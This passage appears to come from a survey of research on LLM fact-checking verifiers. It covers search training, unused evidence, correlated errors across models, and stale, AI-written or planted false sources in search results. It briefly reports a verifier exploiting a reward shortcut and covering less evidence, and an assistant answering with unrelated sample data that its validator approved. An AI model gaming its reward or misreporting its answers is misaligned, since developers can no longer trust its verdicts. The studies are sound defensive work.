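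To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of them without tools. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Scores on older questions therefore overstate how well these agents would check a claim they can't recall from memory.

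### Political claims and ready-made verdicts

A verifier's starting belief should matter less when the right page is easy to find. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on about 6,100 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which accounts for both missed and mistaken uses of each label and weights the six labels equally. A perfect score is 1.

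GPT-4o scored 0.26 from memory, and a version with web search scored 0.76. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.32 to 0.27 with search, and it almost never cited a page. The researchers also built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the six that best matched the claim. This raised GPT-4o to 0.90 without search and 0.92 with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.88 without search.

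These high scores mostly measure how well the models look up a verdict. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of the claims the six summaries included the one for the matching article. Even without the database, GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that poor access to the right information limits these models more than poor reasoning does, but a model can copy a verdict without much reasoning. When the matching summary was missing, the models often gave a label instead of answering that they had too little information.

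A curated database is an excellent tool for claims that professionals have already checked, and its verdicts do not come from the verifier's own memory. But a generator in training mostly makes claims that nobody has checked, so its verifier still has to search.

### Training the search itself

Instead of relying on instructions, developers can train a verifier to search better. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models with 3 billion parameters to check claims with up to three searches of a fixed collection. The model labels the claim "support", "refute" or "not enough info" and lists its evidence. Its reward is

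reward = label × validity + evidence + format.

The label term is 2 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The evidence term is the overlap between the evidence the model lists and the evidence human annotators marked. The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout. Validity makes the label reward depend on the evidence. For the labels "support" and "refute", validity is 1 if the model lists all the marked evidence, 0.5 if it lists more than half, and 0 otherwise.

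Suppose a claim is false and the annotators marked two sentences that refute it. A model that finds both and answers "refute" scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If it finds only one, the correct label adds nothing, and the total is 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. So when a claim is false, this scheme rewards the model for finding counter-evidence. When He and colleagues removed the validity term, one model found a shortcut to the right labels and began to cover less of the evidence after about 60 training steps.

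Training with search raised the share of cases in which Qwen2.5-3B got both the label and the evidence right from 19.0% to 49.1% on FEVER, a collection of short claims not used in training. Training with the same reward but supplying the evidence, so that the model never had to search, reached only 30.1%. For false claims in FEVER, training with search raised the share from 1.7% to 46.7%. Counter-evidence remained hard to find in FEVEROUS, a more demanding collection, where the share for false claims rose from zero to 11.2%.

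The method needs annotators to mark the evidence for every training claim. The researchers also kept only examples that GPT-4o judged perfectly when given the evidence, about 70% of the total. This removed ambiguous and mislabeled claims, but probably also some that language models tend to misread.

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to search the open web with up to 30 tool calls. They blocked fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim, so the model could not look up a ready-made verdict. They first trained it on 4,361 successful searches by a larger model, after GPT-5.1 had reviewed the steps and corrected some of them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on claims it had got wrong at least once in three attempts.

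The model received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0.05 for correct formatting and a bonus of up to 0.15 for searching with few calls. A search with three or fewer calls received no bonus, to keep the model from stopping too early. For longer searches, the bonus halved for every two calls beyond the shortest correct search for the same claim. If the shortest correct search took six calls, a search with six or seven calls received the full bonus and one with eight or nine received half.

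Average accuracy over six collections of claims rose from 50.6% for the original model with the same tools to 57.7% after the first stage and 70.4% after the second. The share of queries and page visits that were exact repeats, measured on one collection, fell from 8.3% to 0.2% in the second stage. The second stage raised accuracy by an average of about 17 points on the three collections that had supplied training claims, but only about 8 on the other three. The final model was right on only 47% of climate claims, and on health claims it did worse than GPT-5.4 answering from memory (57% against 61%).

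Wang and colleagues write that a verifier must seek both supporting and disconfirming evidence, but their reward has no term for seeking both. A model that searches just for supporting evidence loses reward only when this leads to a wrong verdict. *ToE* (2026) describes a more direct design, in which the search agent can choose from eight actions, including searching for counter-evidence.

Neither *Veri-R1* nor *OpenFC* tests its models with a planted suggestion before and after training, so it is unclear whether the models became harder to mislead or just better at searching. The closest evidence comes from the number-rule task, where Jhaveri and colleagues trained models on transcripts produced with the prompts that encourage counterexamples. The trained models looked for counterexamples to their own guesses more often even without those prompts, including in a different discovery task.

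## Evidence that is found but not used

A verifier that searches well still has to open the right page, read it and base its verdict on it. In Xiao and Yu's invented worlds, several models gave the wrong answer after opening a document that supported the right one. An accuracy score does not measure how often this happens with real claims, because a wrong verdict counts the same whether the search missed the evidence or the model ignored it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two causes in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by recording what information their fact-checker had when it reached each verdict.

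Their system searches a collection of passages, selects up to eight and gives them to a judge, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The judge labels the claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence", and marks whether each passage supports or contradicts it. A program then applies several validation rules and changes any verdict that breaks one to "not enough information". The researchers ran the system on 293 claims from FEVER; its harder version, FEVER 2.0; and AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims.

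### A correct reading and a wrong verdict

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence that describes the holiday as honoring those contributions. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, and it marked the passage as refuting the claim, but it entered "supported" as the final verdict. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, a validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information".

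The rule prevented a false acceptance, but the system had already reached the right answer and failed to use it. The same happened with four other false claims. In all five cases, a program that based the verdict on the judge's marks on the passages would have been right.

These claims came from a test in which evidence was easy to find, because the researchers had built small collections from the passages that human annotators marked as evidence. A single search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had all the evidence. More elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls without improving accuracy, since there was almost no evidence left to find.

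The most common error was answering "not enough information" about a claim that the annotators considered settled. This happened 34 times, and the judge had the complete evidence in 33 of those cases. The judge itself withheld a verdict in 15 of the 33, and the validation rules overturned its verdict in the other 18.

The most damaging rule applied to reported statements. If a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", another model call checked whether the passages established who had made the statement and when. This check overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states", for example, triggered the check because the program treated "states" as a verb. Together, the rules lowered the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65 out of 100.

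The judge's own abstentions are easier to defend. When a film was described as science fiction, the judge did not conclude that it wasn't also a horror film. In four cases, it had evidence that a claim came from a satirical or fake news site, but answered that this did not establish whether the event had happened. The annotators had accepted both kinds of inference.

Withholding a verdict can let false claims earn a reward, and 26 of the 33 claims were false. A reward that requires support for every claim would correctly give those 26 nothing. But Binary RAR passes anything that the pages do not contradict, so a verifier that answered "not enough information" about the Labor Day claim would reward it.

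### Ten judges with the same passages

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical passages to ten judges from eight model families. Each judge returned "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had labeled as supported or refuted. Larger models did not do this less often. If the judges had done so independently at these rates, all ten would have reached a verdict on about 16 claims, but they did on 76. Seven or more would have failed to reach a verdict on fewer than one claim, but they failed on 26.

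The judges' abstentions were therefore strongly correlated, even across model families. Some abstentions may have been justified, because the researchers did not check whether the passages in this test contained enough evidence. The test also cannot distinguish a mistake the models share from claims that are hard to judge.

### Full collections

The researchers then repeated the main test with the full sources, which were 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for each AVeriTeC claim, a large archive of web pages. With a single search, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

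More searching did not make up for this. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one, yet it gave the judge complete evidence for fewer claims. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, a difference well within the margin of error. A simpler method, which asked the model after each search whether anything was missing, gained one to four points in a rerun.

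On AVeriTeC, most errors now occurred because the evidence had never reached the judge, although the researchers could only check whether the right web pages had arrived, not the right parts of them. On the Wikipedia claims, by contrast, the number of errors on claims with evidence stayed at 27, and almost all of the loss came from claims that the annotators had labeled "not enough information". The judge often had nothing on the subject of these claims and abstained when it used the small collections, but with all of Wikipedia it received pages on the subject and usually reached a verdict. On FEVER, it labeled 24 of 34 such claims correctly with the small collection but only 6 with the full one. Some of the new verdicts may be right, since nobody checked whether the annotators had missed evidence. If they had not, the results show that a page on the right subject can lead a judge to a verdict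 that the page does not justify.

When evidence is hard to find, failed searches are probably a bigger problem than unused evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined six agents on long searches and found that, for five of them, most wrong answers came after the agent had retrieved none of the documents it needed. Pavlíček and colleagues' results are also limited because they come from one small model and from claims used while developing the system. Repeating an identical request changed the verdict on 20 of the 293 claims, so differences of a few points mean little.

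### Answering from the search results page

The judge in that system always received its passages. A model that browses the web sees only titles and short snippets until it opens a page, and it may answer without opening any. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested this in *Retrieved but Not Read*, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as an athlete's club, a company's revenue or a warning on a drug label. Each fact has an outdated value, which a model may have learned, and a current one, which it usually has to look up.

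In one test, dated August 8, 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, which included Chriss's name, and received 18 results. It opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had become CEO on March 1.

With its own web search, Luna opened no page in 54% of cases. The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of openly available models the same ten saved search results for each fact. The share of cases with no page opened ranged from 3% for gpt-oss-120b to 76% for Qwen3-8B. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For sports facts, the openly available models gave outdated answers 20% of the time from snippets and 2% from opened pages. Snippets showed the new club for 34 of the 47 athletes and the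 old club for 33, so they showed both for at least 20 athletes.

Part of the gap may come from differences between the models, because these comparisons combine all of them. Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate on open questions. A more direct test used 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. The table shows how often three models accepted these outdated claims. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

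| Model | No evidence | Search results, pages available to open | Page placed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures, and it got all 14 cases right when it received the page directly. Qwen3-8B accepted far more false claims with search than without. Every claim in this test was false, so Qwen's good result without evidence may only mean that it rejected nearly everything. But the search results led it to accept claims it would otherwise have rejected, perhaps because snippets that mentioned the old club looked like confirmation.

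Some models fail to open the right page when their search returns it, and others never find it, as in Xiao and Yu's experiment. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave search agents a wrong hint and examined the runs in which they adopted it. In eight of ten such runs by Qwen3.5, the search returned the page with the right answer, but the model opened it in only three of those eight. In 21 such runs by Nemotron, the search never returned the page.

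### Failures shared by models that search

If search made models' errors independent, a question that one model got wrong would be no harder than usual for the others. Walters and colleagues tested this by comparing Luna's results with its own web search to the results of the runs that used saved search results. For each type of failure, they calculated

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

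where p₁ is the failure rate on prompts that Luna had failed and p₀ is the rate on prompts that it had passed. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. In some of the tests, a model checked a "fact sheet" with one outdated line among several true ones.

| Failure | Rate where Luna had failed | Rate where Luna had passed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added sources to a fact sheet without noticing the outdated line | 70% | 26% | 6.46 |
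| Cited a page that contradicts the answer | 20% | 5% | 5.23 |
| Missed the outdated line when checking a fact sheet | 44% | 14% | 4.85 |
| Supplied a source for a false claim | 34% | 12% | 3.91 |
| Wrongly rejected a claim | 45% | 18% | 3.85 |
| Gave an outdated answer | 13% | 5% | 2.80 |
| Accepted an outdated claim | 27% | 16% | 1.84 |

The association was statistically significant for these seven of the nine failure types. For the eighth, citing a web address that had not appeared in the search, the ratio was 1.93 but could have been due to chance. The ninth, inventing quotations, was too rare to test. To check the method, the researchers also measured the ratio for a type of error they did not expect to carry over, and found it was 1.05.

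This is direct evidence that models can share errors even when they all use search. The last row matters most for training, because accepting an outdated claim is a false acceptance. If Luna were the generator and these models were the verifiers, they would accept about 27% of the outdated claims that Luna also accepts, compared with 16% of the other outdated claims.

The correlation is weaker than in some tests without tools. Error correlations calculated from the counts behind the table range from about 0.09 to 0.23, whereas Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.26 for models from different families and Kohli found 0.39 for a panel of judges. Search may have lowered the correlation, but the tasks differed too much to be sure. Luna also received different search results from those in the other runs, so a generator and a verifier that used the same search engine might share more errors.

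The size of the association is also uncertain for other reasons. The runs with saved results include one by Luna, so if the pooled counts include it, part of the association comes from Luna repeating its own mistakes. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they are computed as if every result were independent, although several models answered the same prompts. The researchers also chose facts for which the models' training data were out of date, so shared mistakes should be more common among these facts than among ordinary claims.

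### How the old answer wins inside the model

Even with the right page in the prompt, Qwen3-8B accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims. Walters and colleagues examined the model's internal calculations to see what happens in such cases. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. They used the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into scores for possible next words, to get a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. A related method, the Jacobian lens, gave broadly similar results.

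Three models received a short fact sheet that named an athlete's old club and were asked for the current one. A second version of the prompt also contained the athlete's Wikipedia page, which named the new club. When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When it failed, the new club was ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the last few layers. The same reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

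The page had an effect even when the models failed. When Qwen3-8B succeeded, the page raised the new club's score by an average of 9.5 and lowered the old club's by 7.4. When it failed, the average changes were 3.4 and 2.4. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle United's by 6.0 at one of the upper layers, and Qwen3-8B answered Barcelona. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

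These measurements describe the failures but do not show what causes them, because the researchers did not alter the models' internal states to see whether the answer changed. There were also few failures: 9 for gemma, 13 for Qwen and 34 for gpt-oss. The method tracks only the beginning of a word in each club's name, and a third to a half of replies began with something else. The prompt also named the old club, so some of the old answer's strength may come from the prompt rather than from training.

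Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed fact-sheet checks, repeating the question after each opened page, and the models got 41 of them right. They did not report a rerun without the repeated question for comparison, so chance may account for some of the improvement.

### Removing the evidence

Accuracy does not reveal whether a verifier relies on evidence, because a verdict from memory can also be right. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, therefore took the evidence away. A verifier reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, four times in all. Once the evidence is gone, the verifier should switch to "not enough information". They measure

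share of accuracy retained = accuracy after removal / accuracy before removal,

so a lower value means that the verdicts depend more on the evidence. The table shows the results on FEVER.

| Verifier | Accuracy before removal | Retained after one removal | Retained after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
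| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained on removed evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one removal probably overstate how much the models rely on memory, because the remaining sentences in a document may be enough to settle the claim. That is less likely after four removals, yet GPT-4o-mini and Llama kept a fifth to a third of their accuracy.

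Ordinary fine-tuning on claims together with their evidence made Llama more accurate, but its answers then hardly depended on whether the evidence was there. But the model may simply have stopped answering "not enough information", because the researchers had left claims with that label out of the training data.

One method trains the model on each claim twice, once with the full document and once without the evidence, where the correct answer is "not enough information". This almost eliminated verdicts given without evidence and reduced accuracy on FEVER only slightly. But on climate claims, accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the verdicts the model stopped giving may have been correct answers from memory.

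### Evidence against a confident belief

Relying on memory does the most harm when a verifier is confident and wrong. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) introduced a test for such cases, called PAVE, in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They repeatedly asked seven models whether a claim was true, without evidence, and counted a belief as confident if the answer never changed. Then they supplied evidence.

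Given accurate evidence, the models corrected only 25% to 44% of their confident errors, depending on the model, compared with 27% to 67% of their uncertain ones. The only labels were "support" and "refute", so tossing a coin would have corrected half. If a generator and a verifier confidently shared ten false beliefs, and a search found accurate evidence about all of them, the verifier would still accept six to eight of the false claims at these rates.

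The models did abandon 28% to 70% of their confident correct beliefs when shown misleading evidence. GPT-4o-mini gave up 60% of its confident correct beliefs but corrected only 25% of its confident errors when shown accurate evidence. Part of this difference may come from the evidence itself, because GPT-4o wrote the misleading passages to contradict the truth, while the accurate evidence came from real sources and may have been less direct.

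The models corrected between 24% and 95% of their confident errors about events after their training. All the claims about these events were true, so a model that tended to accept any new claim would have done well. The largest Llama 3 model balanced memory and evidence much better than the smaller ones. Most of the seven models are fairly old, and current models may do better.

A language-model judge may follow its own confident belief even when it is given a reference answer that contradicts it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers that judges were supposed to grade against, and the judges became less accurate because they often relied on their own knowledge instead. They lost almost no accuracy when the replacement matched what they already believed. In the earlier example of a car's average speed, a verifier confident that the answer is 50 km/h might mark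 48 as wrong even when the reference answer is 48.

### Citations that had no influence on the answer

Checking whether the cited page supports the answer may not catch such cases, because the model could have given the same answer from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this in models that answer questions with citations. They found a date or other number that appeared both in the retrieved passages and in the model's answer, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, they concluded that the answer had come from memory.

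Models kept their original answer, despite passages with a changed date, in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be decided, depending on the model. The rate also depended on how far the date had been moved. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer 4.6% of the time when the new date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Ignoring a passage with an absurd date can be reasonable. The citations were the greater problem, because in the four largest models 89% to 100% of the answers from memory cited a passage, although none of the passages still contained the value in the answer.

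The researchers then used a small language model trained to judge whether one text supports another, and measured how well its scores distinguished answers based on the passages from answers given from memory. The results were between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B's answers, where the judging model read only the cited passage, the result was 0.53.

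Abbas and colleagues removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passage contradicted the model's answer, but the checker missed the contradiction. Three similar checkers also failed. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That may be true in ordinary use, where memory and page usually agree, but it doesn't explain the failures in this experiment, where the two disagreed. A stronger verifier that compared the dates directly might succeed, but the experiment did not include one.

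Comparing the probability of the disputed value with and without the passages worked better, with an average score of 0.79, but at most 45% of the answers it flagged had come from memory. The method mainly detects whether the value was already in the model's memory, and the model may still have taken such a value from the passages.

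## Errors in the documents a verifier consults

A verifier that reads the right page carefully will still reach a wrong verdict if the page is wrong. If the generator took its claim from the same page, the verifier will agree with it. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different checks handle this problem, using questions about the reports that companies file with the US securities regulator.

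### A wrong number that every answer repeats

One experiment used 60 questions, each answered by a figure in a known passage of a report. A second copy of each passage was identical except that this figure was multiplied by 0.73, 0.82, 1.18 or 1.27 to make it wrong. Revenue of $500 million might become $590 million. Mistral-7B, a small language model, answered each question five times from each copy.

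With the correct passages, agreement among the five answers averaged 55%, and the most common answer was right half the time. With the altered passages, agreement was 59%, but the most common answer was never right. The answers still agreed because they all drew on the same wrong passage. Treating agreement between repeated answers as a sign that a model is right, as developers often do, would have been a mistake here.

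The researchers compared two checks on the answers from the altered passages. The first was whether the answer's figure appeared in the passage the model had read, and the second was whether it appeared in the original passage. They repeated the test on 40 questions with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons before it answers.

| Check | Mistral-7B answers flagged | Wrong Mistral-7B answers passed | DeepSeek-R1-8B answers flagged |
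|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Against the passage the model read | 35% | 65% | 68% |
| Against the original passage | 77% | 23% | 90% |

Checking against the original passage caught 25 wrong answers from Mistral that the first check had missed. Their figures appeared only in the altered passage, so the model must have copied the planted error. Another 14 wrong answers passed both checks, apparently because they gave some other figure from the passage. Even when a source is correct, finding a figure in it doesn't show that the figure answers the question.

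Mistral also made mistakes of this kind when nobody had tampered with the evidence. Half of its answers were wrong even then, because it had trouble picking the right figure out of raw tables. Rajpurohit and colleagues call this 50% error rate the noise floor. The altered figures therefore did not cause all the errors in the table.

The percentages are also rough, because the test had 60 questions. The 95% confidence intervals are 23% to 47% for the first check and 65% to 87% for the second. The second result is also an upper bound, because the check consulted the one passage known to contain the right answer. A verifier in use would have to find such a passage, which might not exist.

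When the model was instead given a similar passage that did not contain the answer, it mostly declined to answer. A relevant document with a wrong detail therefore seems more dangerous than one that lacks the answer.

The same weakness appeared when the researchers tested their complete research assistant. They asked it about NVIDIA's revenue and the tone of Alphabet's annual report, and it answered both questions with sample data about AMD. Its automatic validator approved both answers because the figures matched the notes the assistant had written them from.

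### A shared source as a common cause

Suppose that a source is wrong about a share *q* of claims, and that the generator and the verifier both follow it when it is wrong. When it is right, each misreads it independently with probability *e*. Then

P(both wrong) = q + (1 − q)e².

If *q* and *e* are both 5%, each model is wrong on 9.75% of claims, and both are wrong on 5.2%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 1%. The correlation between their errors is 0.49, higher than Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same or different families, even though these two models may share nothing but the source.

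The generator may have learned a falsehood from a web page years before the verifier finds that page in a search. A source can mislead both of them because it is old, because it leaves things out, or because a language model wrote it.

### Pages that have gone out of date

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which names Thomas Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The right answer is Luis Enrique. A verifier that consulted a copy of Wikipedia from Tuchel's time at the club would accept the wrong name and reject the right one. An old corpus therefore causes both kinds of error, and the outdated claims it leads a verifier to accept are ones that an older model is likely to have learned.

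Changing the corpus a verifier consults can change an experiment's result. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write biographies and used the same verifier to check the claims twice, once with live web search and once with the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The verifier found support for an average of 12.0 claims per biography with web search and 5.5 with Wikipedia, and the average share of supported claims fell from 35% to 14%.

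They also retrained the model with several published methods, including the reward for accuracy, detail and relevance from Chen and colleagues. The model trained with that reward was slightly less accurate than the untrained one when judged by web search, but significantly more accurate when judged by Wikipedia. The run used only a tenth of the original training, so it provides little evidence about the reward itself. But a developer could have concluded that the training helped or that it didn't, depending on the source.

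Most of the gap probably comes from what the Wikipedia articles leave out, although the comparison does not show how much is due to their age. If many articles had confirmed facts that had since changed, more claims would probably have been supported by Wikipedia alone, but web search also supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did.

How quickly a corpus goes out of date depends on its subject. *Still Fresh?* (2026) found that a later copy of a programming framework's documentation still supported the answers to 202 of 203 questions. Developers had often moved functions to other projects instead of deleting them. The paper warns that for questions about Wikipedia's contents, the answers themselves may change. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable share of the answer keys in popular factuality tests were out of date, so a model's correct answer could be marked wrong.

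Adding the current page only partly fixes the problem of outdated ones. In *HoH* (2025), an outdated passage next to the current one lowered models' performance by at least 20%. Models can also ignore the current page, as they did in the tests with athletes' former clubs.

### Facts that the corpus leaves out

A verifier that requires support will reject a true claim if its corpus doesn't mention the fact. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced an early method for checking biographies against Wikipedia, tested how often this happens. It searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for only 3. The paper concluded that Wikipedia was adequate for the purpose.

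The averages from Amatya and colleagues suggest a larger problem. About 22 claims per biography had no support in Wikipedia, but web search supported about 7 of them, roughly a third. The 2023 sample was small and covered people about whom the rest of the web may also contain little.

Even web search doesn't cover every fact. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Where their labels agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims the verifier had accepted based on web search, but only 65% of its rejections. A generator trained on verdicts with such errors would learn to prefer facts that many pages repeat.

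Gaps are larger in some languages than in others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports. The questions came from six regional services, each in its own language. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services.

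The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they often could not find the Hindi report. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site when answering Hindi questions. One BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbots took a figure of 10% to 12% from English shipping sources.

Across all six languages, 71.5% of the errors arose because the search found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. This share is approximate, because three language models sorted the errors into these categories and all three agreed on only about half of the errors.

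Chatbots from all four companies made similar substitutions, so a developer who chose a verifier from a different company than the generator would still have received the English figure from both. If the English sources were wrong, the verifier would have accepted the false claim.

Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local news, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages. The BBC restricts AI companies' automated access to its site, so verifiers that respect the restriction all miss the same pages. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while three of the other chatbots almost never did.

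*Multi-FAct* (2024) scored biographies against Wikipedia in several languages and found that the error in the score grew as the articles got shorter. Combining the articles from several Asian languages was a partial remedy, reducing the error almost to the level of Spanish, French or German alone.

### Pages that language models wrote

Language models now write many of the pages that searches return. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran the pages that ChatGPT cited through a detector of AI-written text, which classified 38.9% as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions asked for recommendations, a category in which such pages are especially common.

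Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens as the share of AI-written pages grows. They took 1,000 search questions, collected ten web pages for each, and added 20 articles by GPT-5-nano one at a time. By the end, the added articles made up 67% of the pages and about 80% of the top ten results, whether BM25, the formula that matches words, or a language model ranked the pages. Yet the accuracy of answers based on these results stayed at about 68% with BM25 and rose from 68% to 70% with the language model.

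Accuracy held up partly because 67% of the articles contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. GPT-5-nano wrote each article by combining some of those pages. It also answered the questions, and it may have known some of the answers without the documents. The paper reports no run without documents that would test this.

In this situation, a verifier loses independent evidence. Eight of the top ten pages now derive from the same ten originals, so a claim that appears on eight sites may come from a single page. Counting those sites as eight confirmations is the same mistake as counting nine correlated judges as nine votes. Rewriting can also introduce errors. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes questions that a model answered correctly from original news articles but got wrong from versions that another model had revised.

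Druck and Smith studied a narrower case, in which a model retrieves articles based on its own answers. In one version, a model answers a question ten times using a set of web pages. It then expands one of its answers into an article, which replaces one of the pages, and the process repeats. They ran 1,528 simulations of this version and two similar ones, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 79.6% of them, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. For instance, when the question was who the best Twitch streamers are, half of the answers initially named xQc, but after five rounds all ten named exactly the same people.

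Among questions that ask for a comparison of products, people or places, replacing one article raised the share with uniform answers from 3% to 23%. The models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for pages by people. Better quality explains only part of this. Among pages that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the models still cited their own almost three times as often as the others.

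This could mislead a verifier. If a model invents a fact and someone publishes the answer, a verifier built on the same model may find the article and give it extra weight. The simulations do not test this, because they measure how varied the answers are rather than whether they are true, and most of the questions have no single right answer. Druck and Smith also did not test whether models favor articles by other models, so it is unclear whether a verifier from another company would avoid the problem.

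Publishing and indexing take time, so a verifier is more likely to find text written by earlier versions of the generator than text written during the same training run. Pages saved before training, like those used for Binary RAR, cannot contain anything the generator writes later, but they go out of date.

### One false article at the top of the results

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how much one false article can harm a model's answers. They generated four artificial webs with thousands of articles about invented events. After removing questions that a strong model could answer without searching, they asked each of the remaining 587 questions ten times. In one condition, they wrote a false but plausible article for each question and placed it at the top of the first search results. All the true articles remained available, and there was almost no limit on how much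 the models could search.

| Model | Accuracy, normal search | Accuracy, false article on top | Average tool calls, normal → false article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 → 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 → 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 → 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 → 1.13 |

The models barely searched more when the false article was in the search results, and they stayed confident in their answers. People who tried a small sample of the questions got 98% right with normal search and 93% with the false article.

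Yu and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they added misleading articles instead of good ones. With BM25, the misleading articles took up 19% to 24% of the top ten results once they made up at least half of the pool, but answer accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%, and the answers almost never cited them.

Prior knowledge may explain much of the difference. Yu and colleagues used ordinary search questions, so GPT-5-nano could compare a suspicious page with what it had learned. Shah and Ozgur used invented events, so their models had only the documents to rely on. If this explanation is right, a bad page does the most harm when the verifier cannot judge a claim from memory, which is also when it most needs to search. The false articles in the second experiment also answered the exact question and always came first, which may also have contributed to the difference.

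Shah and Ozgur gave the models a plain prompt with no advice on comparing sources, and stronger models have since replaced all the models they tested. Better instructions or newer models might give considerably better results. However, the order of search results also affected nine of the ten more recent models that Xiao and Yu tested.

### What the defenses cost and what they miss

The most direct defense is to check a claim against a source that the generator did not use. This works well for company accounts because an authoritative original exists. Rajpurohit and colleagues propose fetching each figure separately from the filing, or from the machine-readable data that companies submit with it, and also checking that the figure belongs to the right company. That second check would have caught the AMD mix-up. This approach requires at least one more lookup per claim. Most claims in a biography,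 however, have no authoritative record, and two web pages may both be copied from the same third page.

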